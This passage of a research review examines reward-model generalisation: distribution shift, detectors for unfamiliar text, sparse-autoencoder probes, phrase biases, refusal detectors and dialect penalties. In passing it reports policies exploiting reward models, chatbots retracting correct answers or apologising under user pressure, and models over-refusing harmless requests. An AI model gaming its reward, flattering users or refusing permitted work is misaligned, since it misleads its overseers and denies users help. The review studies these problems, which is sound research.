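All three models transfer perfectly from Python to history, including the one that has learned nothing about following instructions. Good accuracy on a distant subject is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right thing. It shows that what the model learned still correlates with quality in the new subject.

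Clymer and colleagues found that their reward models tended to prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. A rule that picks the reply with lower perplexity agreed with the LLaMA-30B reward models on 70% of test pairs, while the reward models agreed with the correct labels on only 66%. The reward models also usually did badly on the shifts where the rule did badly, with a correlation of 0.7 across the shifts.

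The models may not have learned this rule from their training pairs. If they had, the models whose training data best fitted the rule should have copied its mistakes most closely, but the correlation was only about 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning more easily picks up features common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona. Under either explanation, a reply in dialect or with unusual spelling would be at a disadvantage if the base model predicts such text poorly.

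Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on the probing ones. Clymer and colleagues collected 15 difficult shifts of both kinds into a benchmark and tested seven ways of adapting the model. Standard fine-tuning was 94% accurate on familiar data, but a method that was only 86% accurate there transferred better. This method averages the model's internal activations separately for good and bad replies, then scores new replies along the difference between the two averages. Its accuracy was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts.

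For several shifts, replacing just six of the 650 training pairs with pairs from the test distribution greatly changed the outcome. But when the training data always favoured the shorter reply, the model kept preferring short replies even after 10% of the pairs were changed to favour long ones.

### Whether the prompt changes the ranking

*RMGAP* tests whether reward models adjust to the request. For example, someone who asks for a legal definition of armed robbery needs a different reply from someone preparing a talk about it for teenagers. Each of the 1,097 items contains four replies that differ in style, such as formality and length. For each reply, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that reply the most suitable of the four, and then two paraphrases of the prompt.

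A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four replies the same way every time. Each reply is the right one for a quarter of the prompts, so this model would pick the best reply 25% of the time and get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right. Of the 24 model configurations tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was the most accurate on pairs, with 70.0% right, and it picked the best reply 49.2% of the time. A general language model with 235 billion parameters, asked to rank the replies, scored 69.8% and 49.3% on the same two measures. Both models clearly use the prompt, but they still choose the wrong reply about half the time.

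*RMGAP* also reports how often a model gives the same ranking for all three wordings of a request. The Skywork model did so for 58% of requests and the large language model for 16%. A model that ignored the prompt would score 100%, so a high figure isn't necessarily a good sign. Two implicit reward models scored 56% and 59%, about the same as the Skywork model, but their pairwise accuracy was only about 55%.

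A reward model that does well on one unfamiliar test may do poorly on another. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected replies from 20 language models and searched for the pairs on which two reward models disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which reply was better. Of ten reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B came seventh, agreeing with the judge on 37.6% of its pairs. A Llama-based model from the same series came last with 24.9%, although it had the second-highest pairwise accuracy in *RMGAP*'s main comparison.

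The ten rates show how often one judge agreed with each model in the most extreme disagreements. When two reward models prefer opposite replies, only one can match the judge, and the ten rates average 50%. The 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that the model is usually wrong. But the change in order is large enough that a benchmark rank is a poor guide to how a reward model will handle a new kind of text.

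### Detecting unfamiliar text

If accuracy on unfamiliar text is unpredictable, a developer might at least want a warning that a text is unfamiliar. LeVine and colleagues adapted a detector from image classification called the energy score. For a pair of replies with scores a and b it is

energy = −ln(e^a + e^b)

The detector gives each prompt-reply pair an energy, which is supposed to be higher for less familiar text. A randomly chosen unfamiliar pair got a higher energy than a familiar one 73% of the time when the replies were translated, 63% when the prompts were translated and 77% when both were. Guessing would give 50%. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly, the detector got 71% of the other group wrong when only the replies were translated. This is weak performance, as a simple program can tell French from English.

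In principle, the method can also mistake bad replies for unfamiliar ones. Two good replies that score 2 and 1 have an energy of −2.3, while two bad ones that score −3 and −4 have an energy of 2.7, so the bad pair looks less familiar even if it is typical of the training data. The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores also shifts the energy. The method is attractive because it needs only the scores, which may be all that a user of a closed model can see.

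Newer detectors use the reward model's internal states. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) introduces InfoRM, a reward model with a compressed internal representation meant to keep only the information relevant to preference. In this representation, replies from policies that had learned to exploit the reward model lay far outside the cluster of ordinary replies, as measured by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the ordinary replies spread in each direction.

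*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a detector that also corrects the score. A second network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical replies from the policy. It makes larger errors on unusual replies, and the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward before choosing the best of several candidates:

adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error

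Penalizing prediction error makes sense when the unusual replies come from a policy that may be exploiting the reward model, but it could backfire on human writing. Suppose the reward model correctly scores "sorry, my bad, I'll redo it tonight" at 2.0 and an evasive but polished paragraph at 1.0. If the prediction errors are 1.5 and 0.2 and λ is 1, subtracting λ times the error gives adjusted scores of 0.5 and 0.8. The correction reverses a correct ranking because it penalizes unfamiliar style.

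Detectors can also give conflicting results about what is unfamiliar. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained by direct preference optimisation with stronger or weaker constraints to stay close to their starting model. The more tightly constrained policies produced replies closer to the centre of the reward models' training data, but an ensemble of reward models disagreed more about those replies. Across the settings, distance and disagreement ranked the policies in exactly opposite orders. A detector based only on distance would therefore have rated the replies with the most disagreement as the most familiar.

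### The human writing in these tests

Language models wrote most of the replies in these experiments. Even the casual replies in *RMGAP* came from a chatbot told to be casual, and the paper acknowledges in its limitations section that reward models might rank differently on text written by people. The experiments mostly measure how a scorer of assistant replies handles other assistant replies, and they provide little evidence of how it would score a text message or a regional dialect.

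One shift in GENIES trains a reward model on mathematics problems, then tests whether it can predict which of two human comments on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum received more upvotes. Clymer and colleagues report the result relative to the low-perplexity rule, and their figures imply an accuracy of no more than about 60%. The figures also imply that the rule did worse than chance, so readers tended to upvote the comment that was harder for a language model to predict. The task is hard for people too. A student who checked a sample of 23 pairs agreed with the votes on only 14.

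A model trained on some human reactions may not predict others well either. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes models trained on comparisons to predict which of two texts people found funnier. The model trained on Reddit data was 83% accurate on Reddit, but only 52% and 51% accurate on two other humour datasets. A model trained on one of those datasets was 64% accurate on its own data and 72% on Reddit. The Reddit model had apparently learned a lot about what that community finds funny, but almost none of it helped on the other two datasets.

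## Apologies, thanks and admissions of ignorance, tested phrase by phrase

To test directly how a reward model treats apologies, researchers would score human-written replies with and without their apologies, then compare the scores with people's preferences between the two versions. A brief literature search found no study that does this, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from reward models that scored phrases such as "I don't know" and "You're right", and from detectors that flag refusals. Researchers or language models wrote nearly all the text in these tests, so the results may not apply to a message that begins with "sorry, my bad".

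### What apologies accompany in assistant replies

A reward model learns how to score an apology from the replies that contain one, so the other content of those replies matters. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied how 14 chat models respond when a user disputes an answer. Each model answered 210 questions. The researchers objected to every answer, whether or not it was right, with scripted lines ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". About 96% of the answers to factual questions were right. A language model labelled the 32,340 replies. On a sample of 320, it agreed with a human annotator 97% of the time about whether a reply explicitly apologised.

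The chat model apologised in 32.7% of its replies. It kept its original claim in 58.7% of those, or roughly 6,200 replies, compared with 68.1% of the replies without an apology. The share of replies with an apology rose from 22.5% after mild objections to 42.4% after strong ones, which suggests that apologies mostly smooth over the disagreement.

In such conversations, "I apologise" is weak evidence of whether the reply is right or whether the model has changed its answer. The link between apologising and retracting could also vary with the model that wrote the replies. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of all its replies, while a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters did so in 40%. A reward model could learn to link apologies with retractions from preference pairs that mostly came from the DeepSeek model, but not from GPT-5.2's pairs.

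Chatbots also apologise when they have nothing to apologise for. *SaFeRDialogues* (2021) describes an early example from a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters that researchers had tuned to take criticism gracefully. In one conversation, it mentioned that women could not vote until 1920. The user called that history sexist, and the chatbot apologised and promised to reflect. In another conversation, a very small change in the user's wording determined whether it apologised. The researchers were trying to provoke such failures, so the examples don't show how often they happen.

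"Sorry, my bad, I'll redo it tonight" admits a real mistake and promises to fix it later. A chat assistant normally corrects its answer immediately, so this combination is probably rare in preference data.

### Removing a phrase from inside a reward model

Adding a phrase to a reply and scoring it again shows whether the phrase affects the score, but not which part of the change is responsible. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) tried to isolate the cause inside an open reward model. The model was trained on Bai and colleagues' HH-RLHF conversations and built on GPT-J, an older language model with about 7 billion parameters.

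A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few recognisable parts:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₃₂₀₀₀d₃₂₀₀₀

Here h is the hidden state, which has about 4,000 entries in this model, and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at the current token. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce h accurately while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which it is active. Brinkmann trained six autoencoders on different layers of the reward model, each with about 32,000 features.

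To remove feature i, they set its strength to zero, let the later layers process the altered hidden state and compared the new score with the old one. Doing this for every feature would have been slow, so they first estimated each effect from the slope of the score:

estimated change on removal ≈ −fᵢ × (average slope of the score as fᵢ varies)

For example, if a feature has a strength of 2 and each unit lowers the score by 0.6, removing it should raise the score by about 1.2. They made these estimates on the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score differences. They then kept the 300 features with the largest estimated effects and removed each in turn.

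One of these features responded to "I don't know". In a pair where the annotator preferred the reply containing the phrase, removing the feature raised that reply's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected reply's score unchanged. Riggs and Brinkmann also wrote a test in which "I don't know" was the intended answer. That answer scored −7.19, below both a statement that Paris is the capital of France and a "yo mama" joke. Removing the feature closed only part of the gap. The answer also lacked a full stop, which explained some of the rest, since versions with punctuation scored higher.

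By contrast, adding a statement that the user was right and the assistant wrong greatly raised the scores of replies about the capital of France, the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Riggs and Brinkmann traced part of the increase to three features, two for "You're right" and one for "I stand corrected". Removing all three lowered the scores but not to their original levels. Of the phrases they tested, this admission of error is the closest to an apology, and the reward model scored it too high.

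Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer also raised its score. The main feature responded to "No problem" only after a "Thank you", so it had detected an exchange of courtesies and not just a cheerful phrase. Three more features responded to the thanks, the word "problem" and the punctuation after "thank you". Removing all four features brought the score back to that of the plain answer in only two of the versions tested.

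These experiments show that the features help cause the scores, but they don't explain why preference training gave the features those effects. Riggs and Brinkmann suspect that most of the features already exist after pretraining and that preference training mainly changes their weight, though they did not test this.

### What the training pairs explain

A reader of the Riggs and Brinkmann post searched the HH-RLHF training pairs for two strings that the reward model penalised. For each string, the reader counted the pairs in which only one reply contained it.

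| String | Only in the preferred reply | Only in the rejected reply | Share in the rejected reply | Weight that fits the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 58% | −0.33 |
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 83% | −1.55 |

The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to a reward model whose only feature is the string. If the string adds w to a reply's score, the model gives that reply a probability of 1/(1 + e^−w) of being the preferred one. The loss is smallest when this probability equals the observed share, so

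w = ln(count in preferred replies / count in rejected replies)

For "I don't know", this gives ln(165/230) = −0.33. The penalty of about 1.2 in the example above is nearly four times as large. The comparison is rough, because Riggs and Brinkmann looked for large effects and a feature can respond to more than one exact string. Even so, the counts support only a mild penalty, since annotators preferred the reply containing "I don't know" in about two of every five of these pairs. The 395 pairs are also only about 0.25% of the dataset, so the model had few examples to learn from about when the phrase is appropriate.

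The counts for web addresses are much more lopsided, and the reward model penalised several parts of an address separately. This seems hard to reconcile with Bai and colleagues' observation that their crowdworkers often favoured replies with broken links, and the reason isn't clear from the counts.

The same reader objected that the reward model might score the replies in its training data more sensibly, by weighing these phrases against other features, and fail only on the strange replies the researchers wrote. In that case the probes would show a failure under distribution shift rather than a crude rule that the model applies everywhere. Riggs thought this was the most likely explanation for the "Thank you" result. As far as Riggs knew, the assistant in the training data says "My pleasure" only after the user has thanked it.

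A failure under distribution shift still counts if the scorer is meant to judge ordinary human language. But shift explains some of these results better than others. People don't usually thank themselves and then reply "No problem!", so we can learn little from that result about real messages. Shift is a weaker explanation for the "I don't know" result, because the phrase appears in hundreds of training replies and the feature lowered the score of a real preferred reply in the dataset.

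Riggs also called the reward model "pretty bad". Its training data were inconsistent, it separated preferred from rejected replies poorly, and its base model, GPT-J, is limited. One commenter on the post said they would be very surprised to find the same faults in a reward model for ChatGPT.

### Phrases that stronger reward models favour

Later work on a much better reward model found different faults, but not fewer surprises. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, examined Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark when they wrote. They looked for traits that raise a reply's score but make the reply worse. For a trait A, they defined

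R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with A

with a tie counting as half. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a trait counted as a bias if R(A) was above 0 and J(A) below 0.5.

The researchers began with replies from several language models on a given topic. One language model read the replies with their scores and proposed traits that might explain the high ones. Another rewrote replies to add or remove each trait while changing as little else as possible. The researchers kept the most promising traits, had a model suggest variations and repeated the process. For the final tests they used rewriting models from three companies, so that they would not mistake the effects of one model's way of rewriting for a bias in the reward model.

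The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, of which 10 passed the final statistical tests for both the reward model and the judge. One strange finding was that the reward model often favours replies with extra spaces between words. The search found this trait after trying spelling mistakes and doubled words, which had both lowered the score.

Wang and colleagues found that when users asked about plausible events that never happened, adding invented details to the reply raised its score by 2.52 on average. Between two replies to one prompt, a gap of that size implies a probability of about 0.93 that people prefer the higher-scoring one, but the judge preferred the version with invented details only 15.6% of the time. This resembles the result for the election question from Bai and colleagues, where reward models scored a confident but inaccurate answer above an honest "I don't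 know", though Wang and colleagues varied the amount of invention, not whether the reply admitted ignorance.

None of the 17 candidates is an apology, but the search could not have found an unfair penalty for apologising. Such a penalty would make R(A) negative and J(A) at least 0.5, and the search discards traits with those values. Reversing both conditions would allow a search for unfair penalties, but the starting replies would still come from language models, so they might never include casual human apologies.

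A phrase's effect on the score can also depend on the topic. As a check on their method, Wang and colleagues measured seven formatting habits. Across a broad mix of prompts, the reward model favoured only bold type, but when users asked for instructions on everyday tasks, it also strongly favoured lists. A test of apologies on factual questions might likewise mislead us about how the model scores them in a conversation about missed deadlines.

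Christian and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 for the Llama 3 models and 256,000 for the Gemma ones, so they didn't have to choose which phrases to test. The ten reward models' rankings of the greatest thing ever were similar to some extent, but the details varied widely. One model ranked "love" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. Another from the same developer ranked "freedom" higher, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of code.

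Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest this is because these words appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected replies. Researchers give the same explanation for false alarms by toxicity detectors. Reward models could learn to penalize apologies in the same way if apologies appear mostly in replies that annotators reject.

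More common words tended to score higher. The association was statistically significant in all ten models for the question about the "best" thing, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which might explain the pattern for the first two questions. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the association was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A preference for common words therefore seems real for some models and questions, and it would put rare slang at a disadvantage.

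The evasive answers "depends" and "impossible" scored highly whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing ever. "I don't know" scored poorly in the GPT-J model, so a reward model that penalises one way of avoiding a question may reward another. The token search is poorly suited to everyday phrases such as "my bad", which is at least two tokens long and is not a natural answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

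### Which preferences a reward model has to memorise

The tests so far use replies that researchers wrote or altered. Verhoeven and colleagues instead asked which human choices a reward model can predict without having seen them. They trained a Llama model with one billion parameters 25 times on different subsets of PRISM. They did the same with Community Alignment, a dataset in which a single Llama model wrote all the replies. Each preference pair was in the training data for 20 of the runs and absent from the other five. They then calculated

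counterfactual memorisation = P(correct ranking | pair in training) − P(correct ranking | pair held out)

where each P is an average over the runs. If the models give the annotator's choice a probability of 0.95 after training on a pair and 0.40 without it, its memorisation is 0.55. A high value means that the rest of the data taught the models little about this choice, or taught them the wrong thing.

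To find out which pairs these were, the researchers took 84 automatic measurements of each reply's length, politeness, emotion and other traits. A small neural network then predicted the three quantities in the formula from the differences between the two replies and information about the users and models.

The reward models ranked unseen pairs much more accurately when the preferred reply did what the user asked and the rejected one did not than when the preferred reply was a refusal. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models generalise readily to compliant replies but have to memorise cases in which people prefer a refusal. In PRISM, the assistant's disclaimers and comments about itself showed a similar pattern.

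In the PRISM pairs with the highest memorisation, the preferred reply was typically brief and sometimes a single word. The models had learned that people like longer replies, so they had to be trained on the exceptions to score them correctly. A four-word apology might be one of those exceptions, and a reward model could score it too low because it is short, even if the model doesn't penalise apologies as such.

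The strongest predictor in PRISM was which language model had written each reply. When a person had chosen a reply from a generally unpopular model, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs but only moderately worse on pairs from the training data. If some language models apologise more than others, an apology may affect the score partly because it indicates which model wrote the reply.

One of the 84 measurements concerns apologies directly. A classifier scored how much the first sentence of each reply resembled an apology. The table shows how the difference in this score between the preferred and rejected replies related to the reward models' accuracy. A negative value means accuracy fell as the preferred reply became more apologetic relative to the rejected one.

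| Dataset | Effect on pairs seen in training | Effect on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Community Alignment | −0.03 | 0.00 |

The PRISM value for unseen pairs has the sign expected if a reward model penalizes apologies, because such a model would more often misrank pairs in which people preferred the apologetic reply. A separate measure of remorse over the whole reply gives a similar result, −0.04 on unseen PRISM pairs and 0.00 in Community Alignment.

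These values describe the accuracy of the ranking, so they don't show how many points an apology takes off the score. They are also small. The average size of the apology effect on unseen PRISM pairs was 0.05, against 0.14 for partial compliance. The apologies may also simply be a sign of refusal. In Community Alignment, where the apology effect on unseen pairs disappears, only 0.01% of pairs differ in whether the reply refuses, compared with 1.65% in PRISM. Verhoeven and colleagues caution that all their results are associations, not causal estimates.

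This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring how reward models handle apologies. It provides weak evidence of a small problem in one dataset, and chatbots wrote all the apologies.

### When "sorry" counts as a refusal

Refusal detectors use apologies more explicitly. Many studies of chat models need to measure how often a model declines a request, and the simplest method is to search for stock phrases. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a refusal score as the percentage of replies that begin with keywords such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". The rule is easy to apply and works reasonably well as long as assistants phrase their refusals in standard ways. The next table applies these two keywords to replies that a colleague might send.

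| Reply | Begins with a keyword | Declines a request |
|---|---|---|
| "I am sorry, I'll redo it tonight" | Yes | No |
| "sorry, my bad, I'll redo it tonight" | No | No |
| "I can't wait to see the new slides" | Yes | No |
| "No way, ask someone else" | No | Yes |

The rule wrongly flags the first and third replies and misses the refusal in the fourth. It correctly leaves the second unflagged, but only because the writer left out "I am". Adding "sorry" to the list would flag that reply too.

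People can't always agree on what a refusal is either. von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, divided refusals into 16 categories. Some concern things that a model should not do, such as helping with a crime, and others concern things that it cannot do, such as answering a question without enough information. Because the labels are ambiguous, they defined a refusal by the share of annotators who call it one:

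refusal if (annotators who say yes / all annotators) ≥ τ

If two of four annotators consider a reply a refusal, it counts as one when the threshold τ is 0.5 but not when τ is 0.75. Under this definition, whether a reply is a refusal also depends on the request, which matters for short replies. "I can't open the file" declines the task if someone asked for a summary, but answers the question if they asked what was wrong.

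A trained classifier can learn subtler cues than a keyword list, but it can also learn the same keyword. *Refuse without Refusal* separated the refusals in safety training data into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", and an explanation of the reason. Training on the stock statements made chat models rely more on alarming words in the request, so they refused harmless questions about where to "shoot" a good photo. Training on the explanations alone reduced these false refusals and kept the models about as safe. This gives some reason for concern about classifiers, but the experiment tested models that write refusals, so whether stock phrases mislead detectors in a similar way is a separate question.

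ProtectAI's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-rejection-v1* documents one such detector, a classifier with 82 million parameters. ProtectAI, a security company, trained it on refusals from various language models and normal replies from preference datasets. About 10% of the data were refusals. On its test set, the detector caught 98.1% of the refusals (its recall), and 92.8% of the replies it flagged were refusals (its precision).

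Precision depends on how common refusals are. If p is the share of refusals in a collection of texts and F is the share of other texts that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = recall × p / [recall × p + F × (1 − p)]

The model card doesn't give F, but we can calculate it from the formula. If 10% of the test set were refusals, a precision of 0.928 implies that F is about 0.0085, so the detector wrongly flags fewer than one normal reply in a hundred. The table shows what happens in a collection of 10,000 texts if recall and F stay the same while refusals become rarer.

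| Share of refusals | Refusals flagged | Other texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 981 | 76 | 93% |
| 1% | 98 | 84 | 54% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 85 | 10% |

When refusals make up 1% of the texts, almost half of the flagged texts are false positives, although the detector is no worse at telling the two kinds of text apart. The reported accuracy of 0.9887 suggests that refusals made up closer to 12% of the test set. In that case the false positive rate, F, is about 0.010, and precision when refusals are 1% of the texts falls to roughly 49%.

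This calculation leaves out distribution shift. Friends and colleagues probably refuse requests less often than the chatbots in the test set did, which lowers precision in the way the table shows. They may also apologise more often without refusing, which would raise F. Suppose 300 of the 9,900 other texts in the middle row contain an apology and the detector flags half of those 300. If F stays at 0.0085 for the rest, the detector wrongly flags about 231 texts in total, and precision drops to about 30%.

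The figure of one half is an assumption. ProtectAI warns that the detector might not perform well on styles of text missing from its training data, and notes that it is case-sensitive. It could therefore treat "sorry" differently from "Sorry", and people who type quickly often skip the capital. Running the detector on a few hundred labelled apologies from real conversations would give a measured figure.

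## Casual speech, dialect and human writing, tested with paired texts

A paired test compares texts that have the same meaning but differ in form. For example, a reward model could score "sorry, my bad, I'll redo it tonight" and "I apologise for the mistake, and I will redo it tonight" as replies to the same complaint. Both replies promise the same thing, so if the second scores higher, the wording is responsible. Researchers have run such tests on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and pronunciation. They have also compared human writing with machine writing, but those texts rarely have the same content.

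### How a paired test works

For each pair, researchers calculate

Δ = score of the mainstream version − score of the dialect version

If both versions answer the same prompt, subtracting one score from the other cancels the arbitrary constant. Reward models use very different scales, so researchers usually divide the average difference by a standard deviation, which gives an effect size called Cohen's d.

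If four pairs have differences of 0.8, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.7, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.42, so d is about 0.94. If the differences follow a bell curve, the mainstream version scores higher in about 83% of pairs. With a d of 0.1, it would score higher in 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A large d shows that form affects the score, but it doesn't prove the score is wrong, because people might prefer the mainstream version too. To find misrankings, researchers can take a preference pair, rewrite both replies in dialect and check whether the chosen reply still scores higher. This test misses a uniform penalty for dialect, because it lowers both scores equally.

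Both tests assume that rewriting preserves the meaning. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) checked this with an embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. On a scale with a maximum of 1, dialect versions made by fixed rules had a similarity of more than 0.98 to their originals. Tweets in African American Language and their human rewrites in standard English had a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. However, inserting random characters into the tweets gave 0.95, so the measure also depends on how many words the two versions share.

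### Seventeen reward models and African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 12 explicit and 5 implicit reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. They started with 2,985 preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set, and removed the programming items because translating a keyword can break the code. This left 1,843 pairs, mostly in mainstream English.

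They translated the prompts and replies into African American Language with two sets of rules. One changes the grammar, for example by dropping "is" from "What is identity theft?", and the other respells words to reflect pronunciation. Three speakers of the dialect had checked the grammar rules, each of which was at least 91.4% accurate. Linguistics students who speak it had rated social media posts translated with the spelling rules, giving them 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

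All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated pairs, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Some of the new errors concern safety. When the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal above the reply "1234" in mainstream English but below it after translation.

The rules altered the refusal but left "1234" unchanged. Suppose the refusal originally scored 2.0 and the PIN 1.0, and translation took 1.5 points off the refusal. The PIN would then score 0.5 higher than the refusal, even if the model interpreted the translated request correctly. The rules left the rejected reply unchanged in three of the eight errors that Mire and colleagues print. One prompt is "Divide 45 by 9", and the rules turned the correct reply into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", while the wrong reply remained "22.5". Mire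 and colleagues assume that the original preferences still hold after translation, which is doubtful here. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from a penalty for altered text that affects one reply more than the other.

The second experiment measured such a penalty directly by comparing each reply with its translation. Mire and colleagues repeated it with 2,365 human-written pairs. Most of these were tweets in African American Language that people had rewritten in mainstream English, and the rest came from other online sources and transcribed speech. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant preference and the average of the 17 effect sizes.

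| Pairs | Models favouring mainstream English | Models favouring African American Language | Neither | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated by rules | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Written by people | 6 | 9 | 2 | −0.07 |

d ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 on the rule-based translations and from −0.65 to 0.34 on the human-written pairs. The model with the largest penalty on the translations (1.03) had almost none on the human-written pairs (0.08).

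Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour a reply that matches the dialect of the prompt. When the prompt was in mainstream English, the models scored the mainstream reply higher than its African American Language translation, with an average d of 0.62. They also scored the mainstream reply higher when the prompt was in African American Language, with an average d of 0.57. All 17 models did this in both cases, so training on their scores would encourage an assistant to answer in mainstream English whichever variety the user writes in.

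These averages give a rough idea of how much the prompt matters. If g is a general preference for mainstream replies and m is a bonus for matching the prompt, then

g + m = 0.62

g − m = 0.57

which makes g about 0.6 and m about 0.03. The models seem to have penalised the translated replies almost regardless of the prompt. All the replies in this experiment were rule-based translations, so any penalty for awkward translation would appear here too.

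A preference for mainstream replies isn't necessarily an error when the speaker is an assistant. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Applying that result to messages between friends would be a mistake.

### Why the human-written pairs give a different result

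One possible reason is that the human-written texts had no prompts, so Mire and colleagues gave the reward models an empty prompt. A tweet that answers no request is very different from the replies in preference data, in any variety of English. If both versions are about equally unlike that data, the difference between their scores may be small or arbitrary. In that case the human-written test is uninformative, and a penalty might return if the same people wrote replies to real requests.

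The models may have penalised the translations for being unnatural rather than for being in African American Language. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier over both sets. The rules raised the average African American Language score of the chosen replies only from 0.06 to 0.10. In the human-written pairs, the mainstream versions averaged 0.19 and the originals 0.39. If resemblance to the dialect caused the penalty, the human-written pairs should show the larger effect, but on average they show almost none. The classifier learned from tweets and may miss dialect features in long, formal replies, so this evidence isn't decisive.

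The two sets were also translated in opposite directions, so the altered copy is the dialect text in the rule-based set and the mainstream text in the human-written set. If reward models tend to score altered copies lower, they would favour mainstream English in the first set and African American Language in the second, which roughly matches the table. Researchers could separate this effect from that of dialect by having speakers of the dialect write original replies and also translate other people's replies.

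The type of reward model may also matter. On the human-written pairs, the three strongest preferences for African American Language all came from implicit models. Of the 12 explicit models, five favoured mainstream English, five favoured African American Language and two had no significant preference. There were only five implicit models, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

Mire and colleagues see some support for a bias in a further analysis of the human-written texts. Nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to texts that the classifier rated as more typical of African American Language, but the other eight did the opposite, and the strongest negative correlation was only −0.32. This analysis also compares different tweets with each other, so it no longer holds the meaning fixed.

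African American Language is scarce in the preference data, whatever explains the difference between the two sets. For the 13 models with public training data, the average classifier score was between 0.05 and 0.08. Pretraining may also contribute. Yang found that nine base language models averaged about 0.56 more loss per token on questions in African American Language than on standard versions, which makes each token about 1.75 times less probable. Any reward model that favours predictable text, as Clymer and colleagues' models tended to, would therefore put replies in the dialect at a disadvantage.

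### Dialect in the question instead of the answer

Yang tested ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,200 reasoning problems. Each problem had a standard version and a version in African American Language, and the correct answer was the same text for both. The measure was

Δr = r(standard question, answer) − r(dialect question, answer)

where a positive value means that the answer scored higher after the standard question. Eight of the ten models had an average difference that was statistically distinguishable from zero, but five of these differences were positive and three were negative. The direction also changed with the subject, as this table of averages over all ten models shows.

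| Task | Average Δr | Higher score after |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | Standard question |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | Neither (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 | Dialect question |
| Planning | −0.14 | Dialect question |

The effects are small, with a Cohen's d of at most 0.25 in either direction. The averages give more weight to models with larger score scales. The base model's training also seems to matter. A reward model built on the plain version of Llama 8B had a difference of +0.41, while one from the same developer built on the instruction-tuned version had −0.19.

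Yang argues that a reward model that scored only meaning would show no score difference between the paired texts. However, the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores can differ between prompts, so a lower score after the dialect question doesn't mean that the model ranks any answers wrongly. The lower score could still cause errors if someone filtered training data with a single cut-off, because answers to dialect questions would fail more often. Testing whether dialect questions cause misrankings would require at least two answers per question.

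Yang also used Christian and colleagues' method of scoring single tokens as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens that occurred only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens that occurred only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The gap was 0.27 standard deviations overall and 0.24 for African American Language. It was largest for Singaporean and Chicano English, at about 0.4, and almost absent for Indian English.

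This result makes a simple penalty for dialect words unlikely, but it is only weak evidence of a preference for them, because the two groups of tokens differ in meaning. "Calculate" is an odd answer to the question in any dialect, and many of the standard texts were mathematics and programming problems.

The two studies show that reward scores can change with dialect when the intended meaning stays the same, but they don't show a general penalty for African American Language. The penalty is consistent only for replies translated into the dialect by rules. When the dialect is in the question, or when people wrote the dialect text and there is no question, preferences go in both directions. Neither study tested the case that matters most for judging ordinary conversation, in which people write dialect replies to real requests and speakers of the dialect choose the better one.

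### Dialect, noise and informality

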